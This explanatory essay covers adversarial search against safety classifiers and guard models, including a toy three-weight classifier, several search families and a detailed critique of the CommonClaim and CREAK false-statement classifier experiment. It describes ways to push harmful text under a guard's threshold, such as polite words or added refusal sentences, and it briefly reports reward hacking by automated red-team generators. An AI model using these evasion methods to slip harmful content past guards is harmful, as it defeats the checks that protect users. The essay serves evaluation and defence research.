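# Adversarial search as a test of how safety classifiers generalize

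## What safety classifiers learn and how adversarial search tests them

A safety classifier is a learned model that labels text as harmful or acceptable. Forums use them to hold back abusive comments, and chatbot developers use them to block requests for weapons instructions. A safety classifier that checks the prompts or responses of another language model is called a guard model, and developers usually build it from a language model as well. Developers collect and label examples, then train the classifier until its outputs match the labels, instead of writing the classification rule by hand. The learned rule is encoded in anything from a few thousand to several billion numerical weights, and in the larger models no one can work it out simply by reading the weights.

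Adversarial search is one way to find out what rule a classifier has learned. The term covers any procedure, automatic or human, that looks for inputs that move the classifier's score in a chosen direction or make the classifier err. Some of these inputs show that a classifier recognizes a kind of harm absent from its training data. Others show that it reacts to an irrelevant word or lets plainly harmful content through.

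### From labeled text to a score

The training data consist of pairs: a text x and a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for acceptable. For each text the model computes a number z(x), and the logistic function turns that number into a score between 0 and 1:

s(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(x)))

Training lowers the average of a loss, −[y ln s(x) + (1 − y) ln(1 − s(x))], which is small when the score is close to the label. A harmful text has a loss of 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.30 if its score is 0.1. In the simplest classifiers, z(x) is a fixed number, the bias, plus one weight for every word in the text. Each training step moves the weights of all the words in an example by an amount proportional to y − s(x). A harmful example therefore raises the weight of every word in it, including words unrelated to the harm. A harmless word that appears mostly in harmful examples can end up with a large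 positive weight.

Guard models replace the word weights with a language model that reads the whole text, but they learn from labels in the same way. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's family of guard models, describes a training set of more than 1.19 million samples, some labeled by people and some synthetic. Larger language models voted on labels for the samples that had none. Their votes reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed harm and false alarms, with 1 as perfect) above 0.9 against a human-labeled sample, so the training data included some wrong labels.

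The classifier flags x if its score s(x) exceeds a threshold. *OpenAI Moderation Guardrail Usage* documents software in which the classifier gives one score per category of harm and the program compares the highest score with a default threshold of 0.5. A higher threshold produces fewer false positives, meaning acceptable text that the classifier flags, and more false negatives, meaning harmful text that it passes. The mix of training examples also shifts the boundary. The Qwen team found that doubling the share of safe examples made the model more permissive on borderline texts. They added a third label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Which mode scores better depends on the benchmark, because benchmarks differ in what they count as harmful. On a benchmark of real chatbot conversations, the 8-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 68.9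 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, while on another benchmark, Aegis, it reached 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode.

Operators who must avoid annoying ordinary users often fix the false-positive rate first, at 1% say, and accept the resulting detection rate. That detection rate depends on which harmless text they use to set the threshold. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) compares two kinds of harmless text for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google. With ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80 to 95% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. With XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words, it caught 15 to 31%. WildGuard, another guard model, stayed above 97% in both comparisons, so the drop is not inevitable.

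A score of 0.8 means an 80% chance of harm only if someone has checked the scores against outcomes, and only for text like the text used in the check. Some guard models hardly produce graded scores. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examined a guard that writes out its reasoning before the verdict and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. At a 1% false-positive rate, the guard kept about a tenth of its recall (the share of harmful texts it catches), because there were almost no intermediate scores at which to set a threshold.

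### What a held-out test measures

Developers normally train on part of the labeled data and report accuracy on the held-out rest. This catches a model that has merely memorized its training examples, but not one that has learned a pattern peculiar to the dataset, because the held-out examples have the same pattern.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared how well classifiers detect malicious prompts from familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Fomin trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of language models, using about 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts from 18 datasets. On held-out samples from familiar datasets, the AUC (the probability that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one) was 0.997. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the pooled AUC was 0.912. Accuracy on one dataset fell from 94.5% to 69.1%.

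The gap may arise because six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so any feature that reveals which of these datasets a prompt came from also reveals its label. A second classifier, trained to identify the source dataset, was right 96.6% of the time. When one dataset was left out, 28 to 44% of the most heavily weighted features, depending on the language model, lost much of their weight or changed sign. Deleting 14 of these features changed the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features compensated, and Fomin does not claim that such features cause the gap.

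Finished guard models also lose accuracy on new prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared accuracy on 1,300 published prompts with accuracy on 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best overall, lost 57.2 points, while IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost 6.5. The new prompts used professional framings and may have been harder, so these figures don't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity. Difficulty less easily explains the gap between the models, since all of them faced the same prompts.

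### Why several rules fit the same labels

A counting argument shows why more data of the same kind would not remove the problem. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that assign one of k outputs to each of n inputs. After m observations, k^(n−m) functions still fit the data, and they divide equally among the k possible outputs for any unseen input. In their example, n and k are both 19, and the observations are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Both f(x) = x and f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), computed modulo 19, fit these observations, but at x = 0 the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. For a safety classifier, k is 2, so exactly half of the possible labelings that agree with the training set flag any given new sentence.

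The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the same difficulty with an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if someone observes it before a fixed time t and it is green, or if no one does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before t is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the first emerald found after t. The same problem arises when "in the training set" replaces "before t". If a training set of comments contains threats and insults but nothing about chemical weapons, the labels fit both the rule "flag harmful text" and the rule "flag threats and insults, pass everything about chemicals".

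The design of the model, the training procedure and above all the text a language model was pretrained on make some of the rules that fit a classifier's training data much easier to learn than others. Ebtekar and colleagues call this preference an inductive bias and argue that every learner needs one. It makes it possible for a classifier to extrapolate correctly to a harm domain, such as chemical weapons, that was absent or nearly absent from its training data, but it can also favor a rule that nobody wanted.

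Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the second possibility its usual name, shortcut learning. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in one of the other two corners. The network could have sorted the pictures by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or by position, and it learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed.

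In a safety classifier, a shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a spurious trigger, a feature of the text that changes the verdict without affecting whether the text is harmful. Keywords are obvious candidates. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on an open guard model, points out that the vocabulary of weapons, fraud and malware also appears in journalism, legal analysis and defensive security. Developers try to rule out such shortcuts with hard negatives, harmless training examples that resemble harmful ones. Which shortcuts a hard negative rules out depends on what it shares with the harmful example it is paired with. Qwen3Guard's developers paired a request for instructions to make a bomb with one for instructions to make a cake, which teaches the model that "make" is harmless but doesn't discourage it from relying on "bomb". The HaloGuard team wrote pairs that keep the topic and vocabulary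 and change only the intent, across 2,940 subcategories. These pairs constrain the model more tightly, but they still cover only the differences their writers thought to include.

### The search as an optimization

A held-out test draws its texts from the collection. A search goes looking for them. It solves one of two problems:

find x in C that maximizes s(x), or find x in C that minimizes s(x)

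Here C is the set of allowed texts, and choosing it well is much of the skill. Without a restriction, the result may be useless, because the text with the lowest score is probably harmless and scored correctly. The searcher can look for false positives by maximizing the score over harmless texts, or for false negatives by minimizing it over texts that stay harmful. To look for correct extrapolation, the searcher maximizes the score within a harm domain that was missing from the training data, which requires knowing what that data contained.

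People then label x, since the classifier's score is being tested and can't supply the label. Some text, such as nonsense, may fit neither label. The classifier is hackable if text without the property it should detect can still raise its score. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem in a classifier of false statements.

Labeling the finds automatically takes less effort, but when real successes are rare, false reports can outnumber them. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful attacks on a model, most of which turned out to be refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. If 5% of 1,000 attempts succeed, and an automatic checker flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, it reports 45 real successes and 285 false ones, so about six in seven reports are wrong. Human labels can be wrong too. The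 HaloGuard team reviewed harmful prompts their model had apparently missed and judged most of them to be labeling mistakes in the benchmarks. That judgment calls for some caution because the team was reviewing its own model, but anyone who counts errors has to settle such disputes first.

### A classifier with three weights

A toy classifier trained on forum comments can illustrate these outcomes. In its training data, threats to poison people and pets were common, "gay" appeared mostly in insults, and "please" appeared mostly in friendly questions. No comment dealt with water supplies. After training, the classifier has a bias of −3 and weights of +4 for "poison", +3.5 for "gay" and −2 for "please". All other words have weight 0, each word counts once, and the threshold is 0.5.

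| Text | z(x) | Score | Verdict | Label by people | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison the well | −3 + 4 = 1 | 0.73 | flagged | harmful | correct extrapolation |
| a gay couple | −3 + 3.5 = 0.5 | 0.62 | flagged | acceptable | false positive |
| please poison the well | −3 + 4 − 2 = −1 | 0.27 | passed | harmful | false negative |

In the search for the first text, C contains short instructions about wells. "Drain the well" and "guard the well" score 0.05, and "poison the well" scores 0.73. People who read it as a call to contaminate drinking water label it harmful, so under that reading the classifier is correct in a new harm domain. The phrase is also an idiom for discrediting someone in advance, and under that reading the same score is a false positive. The second search starts from "a tall couple", which scores 0.05, and replaces "tall" with other words, keeping only phrases that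 a person might write about a couple. "Gay" gives the highest score. The third search starts from "poison the well" and adds single words that leave the instruction intact. Only "please" makes a difference, lowering the score below the threshold.

Each example the search finds constrains the weights. From the verdicts alone, a searcher can infer that "poison" and "gay" each have a weight above 3, enough to overcome the bias, and that "please" has a negative weight. A searcher who can see the scores can calculate the exact weights, because ln(s/(1 − s)) equals z(x). Since z(x) is −3 for "guard the well" and 1 for "poison the well", the weight of "poison" is 4.

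Changing the threshold cannot fix these errors. No threshold classifies all three texts correctly, because the harmless text about the couple scores higher than the polite one about poisoning. The classifier's correct extrapolation relied on the word "poison" without any learned understanding of water supplies. "Contaminate the well" scores 0.05 and goes through, while "poison ivy" scores 0.73.

### Four ways of searching

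Real classifiers have too many weights and too many possible texts for trial of every word, and researchers rely on four families of search.

Gradient-guided search changes tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model reads, and needs access to the classifier's weights. A program computes how the score would respond to small changes in the numbers that represent each token, uses this to guess which replacements would help most, runs the classifier on the most promising ones and keeps the best. In the toy classifier, the gradient of z(x) with respect to a word is its weight, so the guess is exact. In a neural network, the gradient is accurate only near the current text, so the program has to repeat the cycle many times. The method can expose sensitivities that no person would think of, but the strings it produces are often unreadable and therefore hard for people to label. It is also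 an open question whether such strings reveal real features of a classifier, an issue that arises again with jailbreak detectors.

A second family of methods trains a language model to write the inputs, with the score as its reward. This needs no access to the weights. Casper and colleagues trained a prompt generator for GPT-2-xl, an early language model, and used a toxicity classifier to score GPT-2-xl's continuations, so C was in effect whatever GPT-2-xl could be led to write. A separate toxicity classifier, used in place of human judges, labeled under 1% of the unprompted text as toxic, compared with 31% of the text written from the generator's prompts. A trained generator can produce many samples, which makes recurring themes easy to spot, but it will also exploit any quirk in its reward. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports simpler attacks and more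 reward hacking of this kind when the reward came directly from an automatic detector for a single goal.

A rewriting search prompts a language model to rephrase a text without changing its meaning. The classifier scores the versions, and the loop continues from the most promising one. The results are fluent, so people can label them, and they show how the classifier reacts to tone, format and framing. But the rewrites also reflect the model's usual style. The HaloGuard report warns that freely generated prompts tend to be cleaner and more uniform than what real users type. The model may also soften the request, in which case a low score is not an error.

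Human attackers know slang, irony and local politics, and they can tell at once whether a text still has its intended meaning. But they work slowly, there are few of them, and what they find depends on who they are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the composition of a testing team, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results considerably.

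Automatic searches share a weakness that the toy classifier already displays. A program that only maximizes the score will report "poison" forever and never mention "gay", because 0.73 is more than 0.62. Yet the second find is the one the developers need to hear about. The usual remedy is a diversity term. For a batch of texts the search then maximizes

average of s(x) + λ · average distance between the texts

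where the distance comes from numerical representations of the texts and λ sets its importance. Casper and colleagues used a term of this kind, computed on the prompts. When they removed it, their generator collapsed into prompts made almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", none of which produced toxic text. Another remedy changes the goal itself. In *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) the generator learns to produce each text with a probability proportional to its reward, which in the toy case would give the two phrases in a ratio of 73 to 62.

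Neither remedy gives much assurance that a search has covered the range of possible attacks. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained attackers against a language model in three runs, with success as the only reward. After 24 updates, the attacks kept 61 to 63% of their original spread, while the success rate had risen by between 58 and 81 percentage points. Someone tracking only the success rate would have thought the search was improving. Generators can also satisfy a diversity term with superficial changes; *PIPETTE* (2026) found generators that varied the wording around a few strategies. In the experiments on the general-purpose attacker, a diversity reward improved some runs and made others collapse.

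### Finding an error and counting errors

A confirmed find proves that the error exists, but it doesn't show how often users encounter it, because a search deliberately tries unusual inputs. The frequency also depends on where the classifier is used. With its weight of +3.5 on "gay", the toy classifier would misclassify a large share of the posts on a forum for gay parents and almost none on a forum about bicycle repair.

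Attack success rates do not measure how common a classifier's errors are in real traffic. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that these rates depend on the choice of attacks, the judge and how testers combine repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 5%, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 92%, so testers could report either number for the same system. Estimating how common errors are requires labeling a random sample of real traffic.

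A search that finds nothing is even harder to interpret. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides when test prompts are independent. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 are multiplied by only 0.77. Clean results are more informative at failure rates around 1%, where 138 clean prompts are enough to halve the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5%. For an active search, the value of an empty result depends on how much more often the search would succeed against a bad system than against a good one. If it would break 90% of both, an empty result does not help distinguish them.

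### From a found input to its cause

An input found by adversarial search shows that the classifier errs on that text, but not which part of the text causes the error. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) gives an example of partial evidence about a cause. On harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, the guard model Granite flagged 1.77% of those with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The additional words are the obvious explanation for the increase, but prompts with three of them may also differ in length or subject.

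In a counterfactual test, the tester changes one suspected feature, keeps the meaning as constant as possible and compares the two scores. In the toy case, replacing "a gay couple" with "a married couple" lowers the score from 0.62 to 0.05. Neither text is harmful, so "gay" is a spurious trigger. Deleting "please" from "please poison the well" raises the score from 0.27 to 0.73, though the request is just as harmful without it. Similarly, *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that adding a sentence of refusal to harmful responses flipped guard models' verdicts.

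Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, turned the test into an automatic procedure. One language model proposes surface features, statistics pick out those that go with a label in the training data, and a second language model edits each feature out of real examples. A short program checks that the feature is gone, and a third model checks that the meaning has survived. The measure is the average change in the classifier's probability for the suspect label:

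Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

If Δp is clearly negative, the classifier was using the feature. This step is needed because a classifier may not learn every pattern in its training data. On a task that asks whether one sentence contradicts another, the strongest contradiction cue multiplied the odds of that label by ten, but neither of the two classifiers tested, BERT and the newer RoBERTa, relied on it. BERT used three other contradiction cues that RoBERTa ignored after training on the same data. On comments labeled for toxicity, by contrast, the procedure picked out ten features, six of them based on words for demographic groups, and both classifiers used all ten when the edits removed features jointly.

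The procedure also gave a negative result on film reviews. Words of praise and blame predict the label very well there, but removing them while preserving the sentiment barely changed the classifier's output for any of the 13 features tested. An edit that removes one word of praise but keeps the review favorable has to express the praise in another way, so the test does not penalize a classifier for using words that carry the meaning.

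The edits are the procedure's weak point. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label, but in the other six the meaning changed along with the feature. Even a faithful edit alters length, rhythm or neighboring words, and when several suspected features occur together, the procedure often removes them together. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat Δp as an upper limit on what any single feature contributes. In the toy classifier, one substitution is enough to measure a word's effect, because the word has the same weight in every sentence. In a neural network, the effect depends on the surrounding words, so a tester has to repeat the edit across many different texts to show more than that the word mattered in one of them.

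## Classifiers of false statements: the CommonClaim and CREAK experiment

A classifier of false statements is harder to test than a classifier of insults, because whether a statement is false depends on the world as well as on its wording. In 2023 Casper and colleagues used one adversarial search method and one target model to test three such classifiers, each trained on different labels, and the search raised the scores of all three. With one classifier, the search ended in garbled political accusations, a subject almost absent from its training examples of falsehood. They took this as a sign that it had learned to recognize misinformation beyond its training topics. With the other two, the search ended in violent text and strings of programming vocabulary. The experiment therefore seems to show one classifier that extrapolated correctly and two that were hackable, though the evidence for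 the hackability is much stronger than the evidence for the extrapolation.

### Building the classifier before the search

Earlier automatic searches for bad model output began with an existing classifier that defined "bad". Casper and colleagues saw limited value in this because anyone with a good classifier can use it to filter the model's output, and so has less need to know which prompts cause bad output. They wanted a method for finding failures that nobody has defined yet, and theirs has three steps. In Explore, testers sample widely from the target model. In Establish, people look at the samples, decide what counts as a failure, label examples and train a classifier on them. In Exploit, a prompt generator learns to make the target model produce text that the classifier flags.

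The toxicity trial with GPT-2-xl was the first test of the method. When the diversity reward was removed in that trial, the generator collapsed into repeating a few words. Those words may have scored well with the classifier that supplied the reward, which would make that classifier hackable, or the generator may have got stuck repeating words that earned no reward. The count of toxic completions is zero in both cases, so it can't show which one happened.

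### Labeling 20,000 statements

The main experiment targeted GPT-3-text-davinci-002, an OpenAI language model from 2022. A language model that writes freely mostly produces its most probable kinds of sentence, so a random sample would contain few of the others. Casper and colleagues therefore converted GPT-3's sentences into embeddings, lists of numbers that place sentences with similar meanings close together, and grouped them with the k-means algorithm. This algorithm starts with k centers, assigns each sentence to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its sentences, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Sampling across the groups makes rare kinds of statement more likely to be included.

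CommonClaim is a set of 20,000 statements that contract workers labeled as true, false or neither, based on common knowledge. The workers first had to answer six test questions correctly. A statement counted as true if a typical adult would find it accurate, so "Harry Potter is a wizard" was true even though Harry Potter does not exist. "Neither" covered opinions, vague claims, incomplete sentences and claims without context, such as "Customers enjoy the new system." It also covered statements about things most people don't know, such as which mammal is the world's smallest.

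The label "false" also covered more than factually false statements. It included statements that a typical adult would find misleading, dishonest or "BS", and workers were told to choose it for anything that sounded simply absurd. Ungrammatical sentences were supposed to get a different label. Absurd and ungrammatical sentences can be hard to tell apart, which matters here because the search often produces sentences that are both.

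The classifier was an ensemble of five copies of RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained to choose among the three labels. With an ensemble, the search gains less from exploiting a quirk of any single copy, but it can still exploit a shortcut that all five learned from the same labels. The classifiers were right on only 44% of the held-out statements that people had labeled false.

The figures also allow a rough estimate of how many of the flags were wrong. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) uses a subset of CommonClaim that keeps only true and false statements, with surplus true ones removed to make the two groups equal. The subset has 4,450 statements, so 2,225 are false, or about 11% of the original 20,000. The human-labeled classifier flagged 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false. Even if it had caught every false statement, the other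 19 percentage points would have been statements that people had labeled true or neither, so nearly two thirds of the flags would have been wrong. With a detection rate of 44%, correct flags would cover only about 5% of the statements, and five in six flags would be wrong. This estimate may be too harsh, because the later researchers may have counted fewer statements as false than the original team did. But a classifier with that detection rate could flag 30% of the collection without a mistake only if 68% of the statements were false.

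In the last step, Casper and colleagues trained a prompt generator against this ensemble as they had in the toxicity trial, with a diversity reward and with GPT-3 as the target.

### The same search against three classifiers

To find out how much the human labels contributed, they repeated the last step with two other classifiers. They trained one on the same 20,000 statements, which ChatGPT-3.5-turbo had labeled using the same three labels, and the other on CREAK, an existing collection of true and false claims written by people. They ran the search twice against each classifier.

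| Training labels | Labels available | Flagged false before the search | Flagged false after it | Text that the search found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, on GPT-3's statements | true, false, neither | 30% | 74% | political accusations in both runs |
| ChatGPT, on the same statements | true, false, neither | 17% | 76% | sexual violence in one run, programming terms in the other |
| CREAK | true, false | 61% | 95% | abuse in one run, violent crime in the other |

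Every percentage in the table comes from the classifier under attack. A rise from 30% to 74% shows only that the search raised that classifier's score, which it would also have done if the classifier were detecting something unrelated to falsehood. The toxicity trial was better in this respect because it used a second classifier to do the counting.

The rises are also hard to compare directly, because a share that starts at 61% can rise by at most 39 percentage points. The search multiplied the odds of being flagged (the share flagged divided by the share passed) by 6.6 for the human-labeled classifier, 12 for the CREAK classifier and 15 for the ChatGPT-labeled classifier. By that measure, the human-labeled classifier was least affected by the search, though two runs each are too few to rank the classifiers with much confidence.

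The prompts concerned American politics, which was rare among the statements that people had labeled false. Casper and colleagues found none about Republicans or Congress, one about Democrats, one about Barack Obama and one about Russian politics. A classifier that had only memorized topics would have been unlikely to flag American politics. They inferred that this one had learned something more general about falsehood, and that GPT-3's continuations of these prompts were often disinformation. They found no comparable tendency toward false claims with the other two classifiers. They suspected that biased labels had made those classifiers more hackable, but called the cause unclear.

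### Whether the political text was false

The paper gives no human labels for the political completions. It prints ten examples, five from each run, chosen at random from those the classifier flagged. In the first run's prompts, Republicans accuse someone, usually of exploiting claims about Russia. In the second run's prompts, Obama predicts that Republican candidates will do something terrible. GPT-3's continuations mostly end abruptly or become incoherent. One mentions a "President Donald Trudeau", another has presidential nominees buying steroids, and two or three are nearly complete sentences.

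Some of this text is false on any reading, since there has been no President Donald Trudeau. But most of the examples would be "neither" under the labelers' instructions, because they are incomplete, ungrammatical or lack the context needed to check them. The classifier labeled them "false" even though "neither" was an available label. If the instructions are the standard, many of the ten are classifier errors and count against the claim that it extrapolated correctly. The prompts also supplied much of the suspicious content. For example, a sentence that begins with an invented threat from Obama is already close to misinformation before GPT-3 continues it.

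The count of political statements in the training data is also incomplete, because it includes only those labeled false and omits those labeled true or neither. If there were very few of those too, the classifier was working far outside its training topics, as Casper and colleagues assumed. If there were hundreds, it had been trained on many political statements, most of them not false, and its flags would need another explanation. The only false statement about Obama says that he "is the current President of the United States", which had been true until January 2017, and nothing in its wording shows that it was false when people labeled it.

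The low accuracy on ordinary false statements weakens the case further, but it isn't conclusive. A classifier can be inaccurate near its threshold and still give its highest scores to the most blatant falsehoods, in which case a search for high scores would lead to them. This would explain the political text only if GPT-3's political completions were more clearly false than anything else the generator could elicit from it, and nobody measured whether they were.

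Other explanations fit the printed examples about as well. The classifier may respond to the names of politicians and parties, or to the language of accusation, which is common in statements people distrust. It may also give high scores to broken text, which turned up with all three classifiers. Broken text may therefore account for part of each classifier's high scores, but it cannot explain why only one classifier led to political text.

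That difference between the classifiers is the best evidence for some link with politics. If two of the six runs would have ended in politics whatever the labels were, the chance that both would be runs against the human-labeled classifier is one in 15, since there are 15 ways to choose two runs from six. The two runs also reached politics by different routes, one through Russia and one through Obama. The result was therefore probably not an accident, but both runs attacked the same ensemble, so they are little evidence of how another ensemble, trained on a fresh set of human labels, would behave. Any link with politics could just as well be a spurious trigger.

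The contrast with the other classifiers also depends on how charitably one reads the output. The second run of the search against the CREAK classifier produced garbled reports of murders and assaults, some of which named places. If a garbled report that Republicans accuse Democrats of something counts as misinformation, a report of an invented murder in Maryland arguably does too. Someone labeling both sets of examples without knowing which classifier they came from might put them in the same category.

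Casper and colleagues posted the paper in June 2023 and revised it twice, the last time in October. They call the text "false" in some parts and versions of the paper and "dishonest" in others, which is a stronger claim. A dishonest statement is one that the speaker believes to be false. A classifier that reads only the finished sentence has no information about what GPT-3 represented as true, so the experiment is at best about falsehood.

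### A control with true political statements

A few hundred new sentences would separate the explanations. The most useful ones are fluent political statements that are plainly true, which the search would never have produced because nothing rewarded it for them. Each needs a false partner that differs by as little as possible. "Barack Obama was elected president as a Democrat" could be paired with the same sentence ending in "as a Republican". A third set would consist of true sentences about cooking or gardening with their words shuffled. The explanations predict different verdicts:

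| Text | If the classifier recognizes falsehood | If it reacts to political names | If it reacts to broken text |
|---|---|---|---|
| True political statement | passed | flagged | passed |
| False political statement | flagged | flagged | passed |
| Shuffled sentence about cooking | passed, as "neither" | passed | flagged |

One hundred pairs would probably be enough. If the classifier kept its 44% detection rate on politics, it would flag about 44 of the false statements and should flag far fewer of the true ones. If it responded only to names, the two counts would be roughly equal. If it responded to both names and truth, the difference between the counts would measure how much the truth of a statement adds to the effect of the names.

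The same kind of test is worth running on the search's own output. A tester could fix the grammar of the political completions but keep the names, or replace the politicians with football clubs but keep the broken grammar, and see which change lowers the score. To establish how much of the elicited text was false, people would also have to label a random sample of the completions under the original instructions, without knowing how the classifier scored them. The pairs can't establish this, because they test how accurately the classifier scores political statements.

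### What the CREAK classifier had learned from

CREAK's weakness in this experiment is easier to explain because Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2021) documented the dataset carefully. They asked crowdworkers to pick one of five Wikipedia topics and write one true and one false claim about it. The dataset has about 13,000 claims by 684 people. One true claim is that Harry Potter can teach classes on flying a broomstick, and one false claim is that François Mitterrand became a senator for Texas in 2001. Judging these claims takes knowledge of the topic and usually some common sense.

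The 10,176 training claims are half true and half false. GPT-3's statements had a different mix, and a classifier's scores reflect the mix in its training data. Suppose that 11% of GPT-3's statements are false, as estimated above, and that one of them has a 20% chance of being false, or odds of 0.25. Training on an even split multiplies those odds by 0.89/0.11, or about 8, which raises them to about 2 and the probability to 67%. That is well over the threshold, even though the classifier made no mistake about the statement's content. This effect may account for part of the 61% of ordinary statements that the CREAK classifier flagged, a share that Casper and colleagues considered far too high.

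CREAK also lacks the kinds of text that the search produced. Onoe and colleagues asked crowdworkers for false claims that were at least plausible and told them to avoid writing anything harmful about a person or group. They removed subjective, ambiguous and outlandish claims from the evaluation sets by hand, about 18% of what the crowdworkers had written. These rules are sensible for a test of common sense, but they mean that a classifier trained on CREAK was trained on little or no abuse, violent crime or gibberish, and has only two labels for such text.

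The classifier is fragile even on familiar kinds of claims. A large RoBERTa model trained on CREAK reached 80.3% accuracy on the test set but only 61.5% on a contrast set of 100 pairs, in which a small edit makes one claim true and the other false. In one pair, the first claim says the Beatles released their first album on vinyl, and the second says they released it on Spotify. Giving both claims in every pair the same verdict would score 50%, so a classifier could reach 61.5% by judging both claims correctly in only 23 pairs and giving the same verdict within each of the rest. People averaged 92.2% on these pairs, and a model with 3 billion parameters reached 70%.

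In another test, Onoe and colleagues deleted the topic (the person or thing discussed) from every claim. RoBERTa still got 67.3% right, compared with 51.6% for always giving the more common answer. Some of this improvement is legitimate, because certain things are unlikely to be true of anyone, but part of it may come from wording. "And", "many" and "several" were significantly more common in true claims, and "not" and "only" in false ones. There were only 14 such words, half as many as in FEVER, a larger fact-checking collection where giveaway phrases are a well-known problem. A classifier that used word counts alone reached 60.3%.

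Onoe and colleagues warned against using CREAK to train general fact-checkers. The hacked classifier is a fair illustration of why, but it provides little evidence of how a two-label dataset would perform if its statements came from the target model.

### How much the "neither" label helps

Casper and colleagues considered the third label necessary for GPT-3's statements, and there is a good mathematical reason to expect it to help. A classifier with two labels computes a number for each, z(true) and z(false), and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

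p(false) = e^z(false) / (e^z(true) + e^z(false))

p(false) depends only on the difference between z(true) and z(false). A line of gibberish with z(true) = −2 and z(false) = 0 resembles a false statement only weakly, but it resembles a true one even less, so p(false) is 0.88. A third label adds e^z(neither) to the denominator. If z(neither) is 2, p(false) falls to 0.12, and a search for high-scoring text would have to find something that looks more like a falsehood.

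The benefit depends entirely on the classifier giving gibberish a high value for "neither". It learns that value from examples, and most of the examples in the labelers' instructions are fluent sentences that are vague, obscure or a matter of taste. A classifier can learn from these that "New York City is a wonderful city" is neither true nor false without learning anything about a string of programming terms. To be confident that a search can't end in gibberish, developers would have to include gibberish in the classifier's training set, including some from earlier searches.

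Adding a third label, "neither", was not enough to prevent hacking. The ChatGPT-labeled classifier had the same 20,000 sentences and three labels as the human-labeled one, yet the search raised the share of text it flagged from 17% to 76% with material that made no checkable claim. The human-labeled classifier also classified many fragments as "false" that belonged under "neither". It remains unknown whether the label is necessary, because the only classifier without it also had different sentences, writers and proportions of true and false statements.

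Isolating the effect of the third label would take four classifiers, all trained on GPT-3's statements. Two would use human labels and two would use ChatGPT's. In each pair, one classifier would have the third label and the other would train without the statements in that category. Casper and colleagues built two of the four. Because each search can give different results, each classifier would need many more than two runs, preferably against several separately trained ensembles.

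The comparison between people and ChatGPT is cleaner, since only the labels differ. One plausible reason for the difference is that careless errors and consistent errors have unequal effects on a search. Suppose, with two labels for simplicity, that a labeler flips each label at random with probability ε. If a type of statement is really false with probability p, the training data will show it as false with probability

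ε + (1 − 2ε)p

and that is the score a well-trained classifier will learn to give. For any ε below one half, the expression rises with p, so the order of the statements is unchanged. A search that climbs toward the highest score will still climb toward falsehood. Consistent errors don't cancel in this way. If a labeler always calls a certain harmless style false, the classifier will learn to give that style a high score, and the search will find it.

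A single language model with a single set of instructions seems more likely to repeat the same mistake than a group of people. Nobody has established that this happened here. Researchers could check by examining the statements on which people and ChatGPT disagreed, particularly any that mention violence or contain code. The comparison also used only one chatbot, from early 2023, so it doesn't support a general rule that model-written labels produce hackable classifiers.

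### Later work with truth labels and searches

None of the closest studies from 2025 and 2026 repeats the comparison of the three classifiers. Researchers have mostly used CommonClaim to look for representations of truth inside language models. The version with 4,450 statements drops the "neither" category, so it cannot be used to test whether that label makes a classifier harder to hack.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses a third category, with collections of true, false and "neither" statements about subjects such as cities and medicines. In CommonClaim, "neither" meant that a typical adult couldn't judge the statement, but here it means that no language model could have learned the answer, because the statement contains invented words. One example is a claim about whether a "Kharter" is a synonym of a "greging". These statements would be useful additions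 to the controls above, because they are grammatical, free of politics and violence, and impossible to verify. If a classifier called most of them false, it would be treating unfamiliar statements as false.

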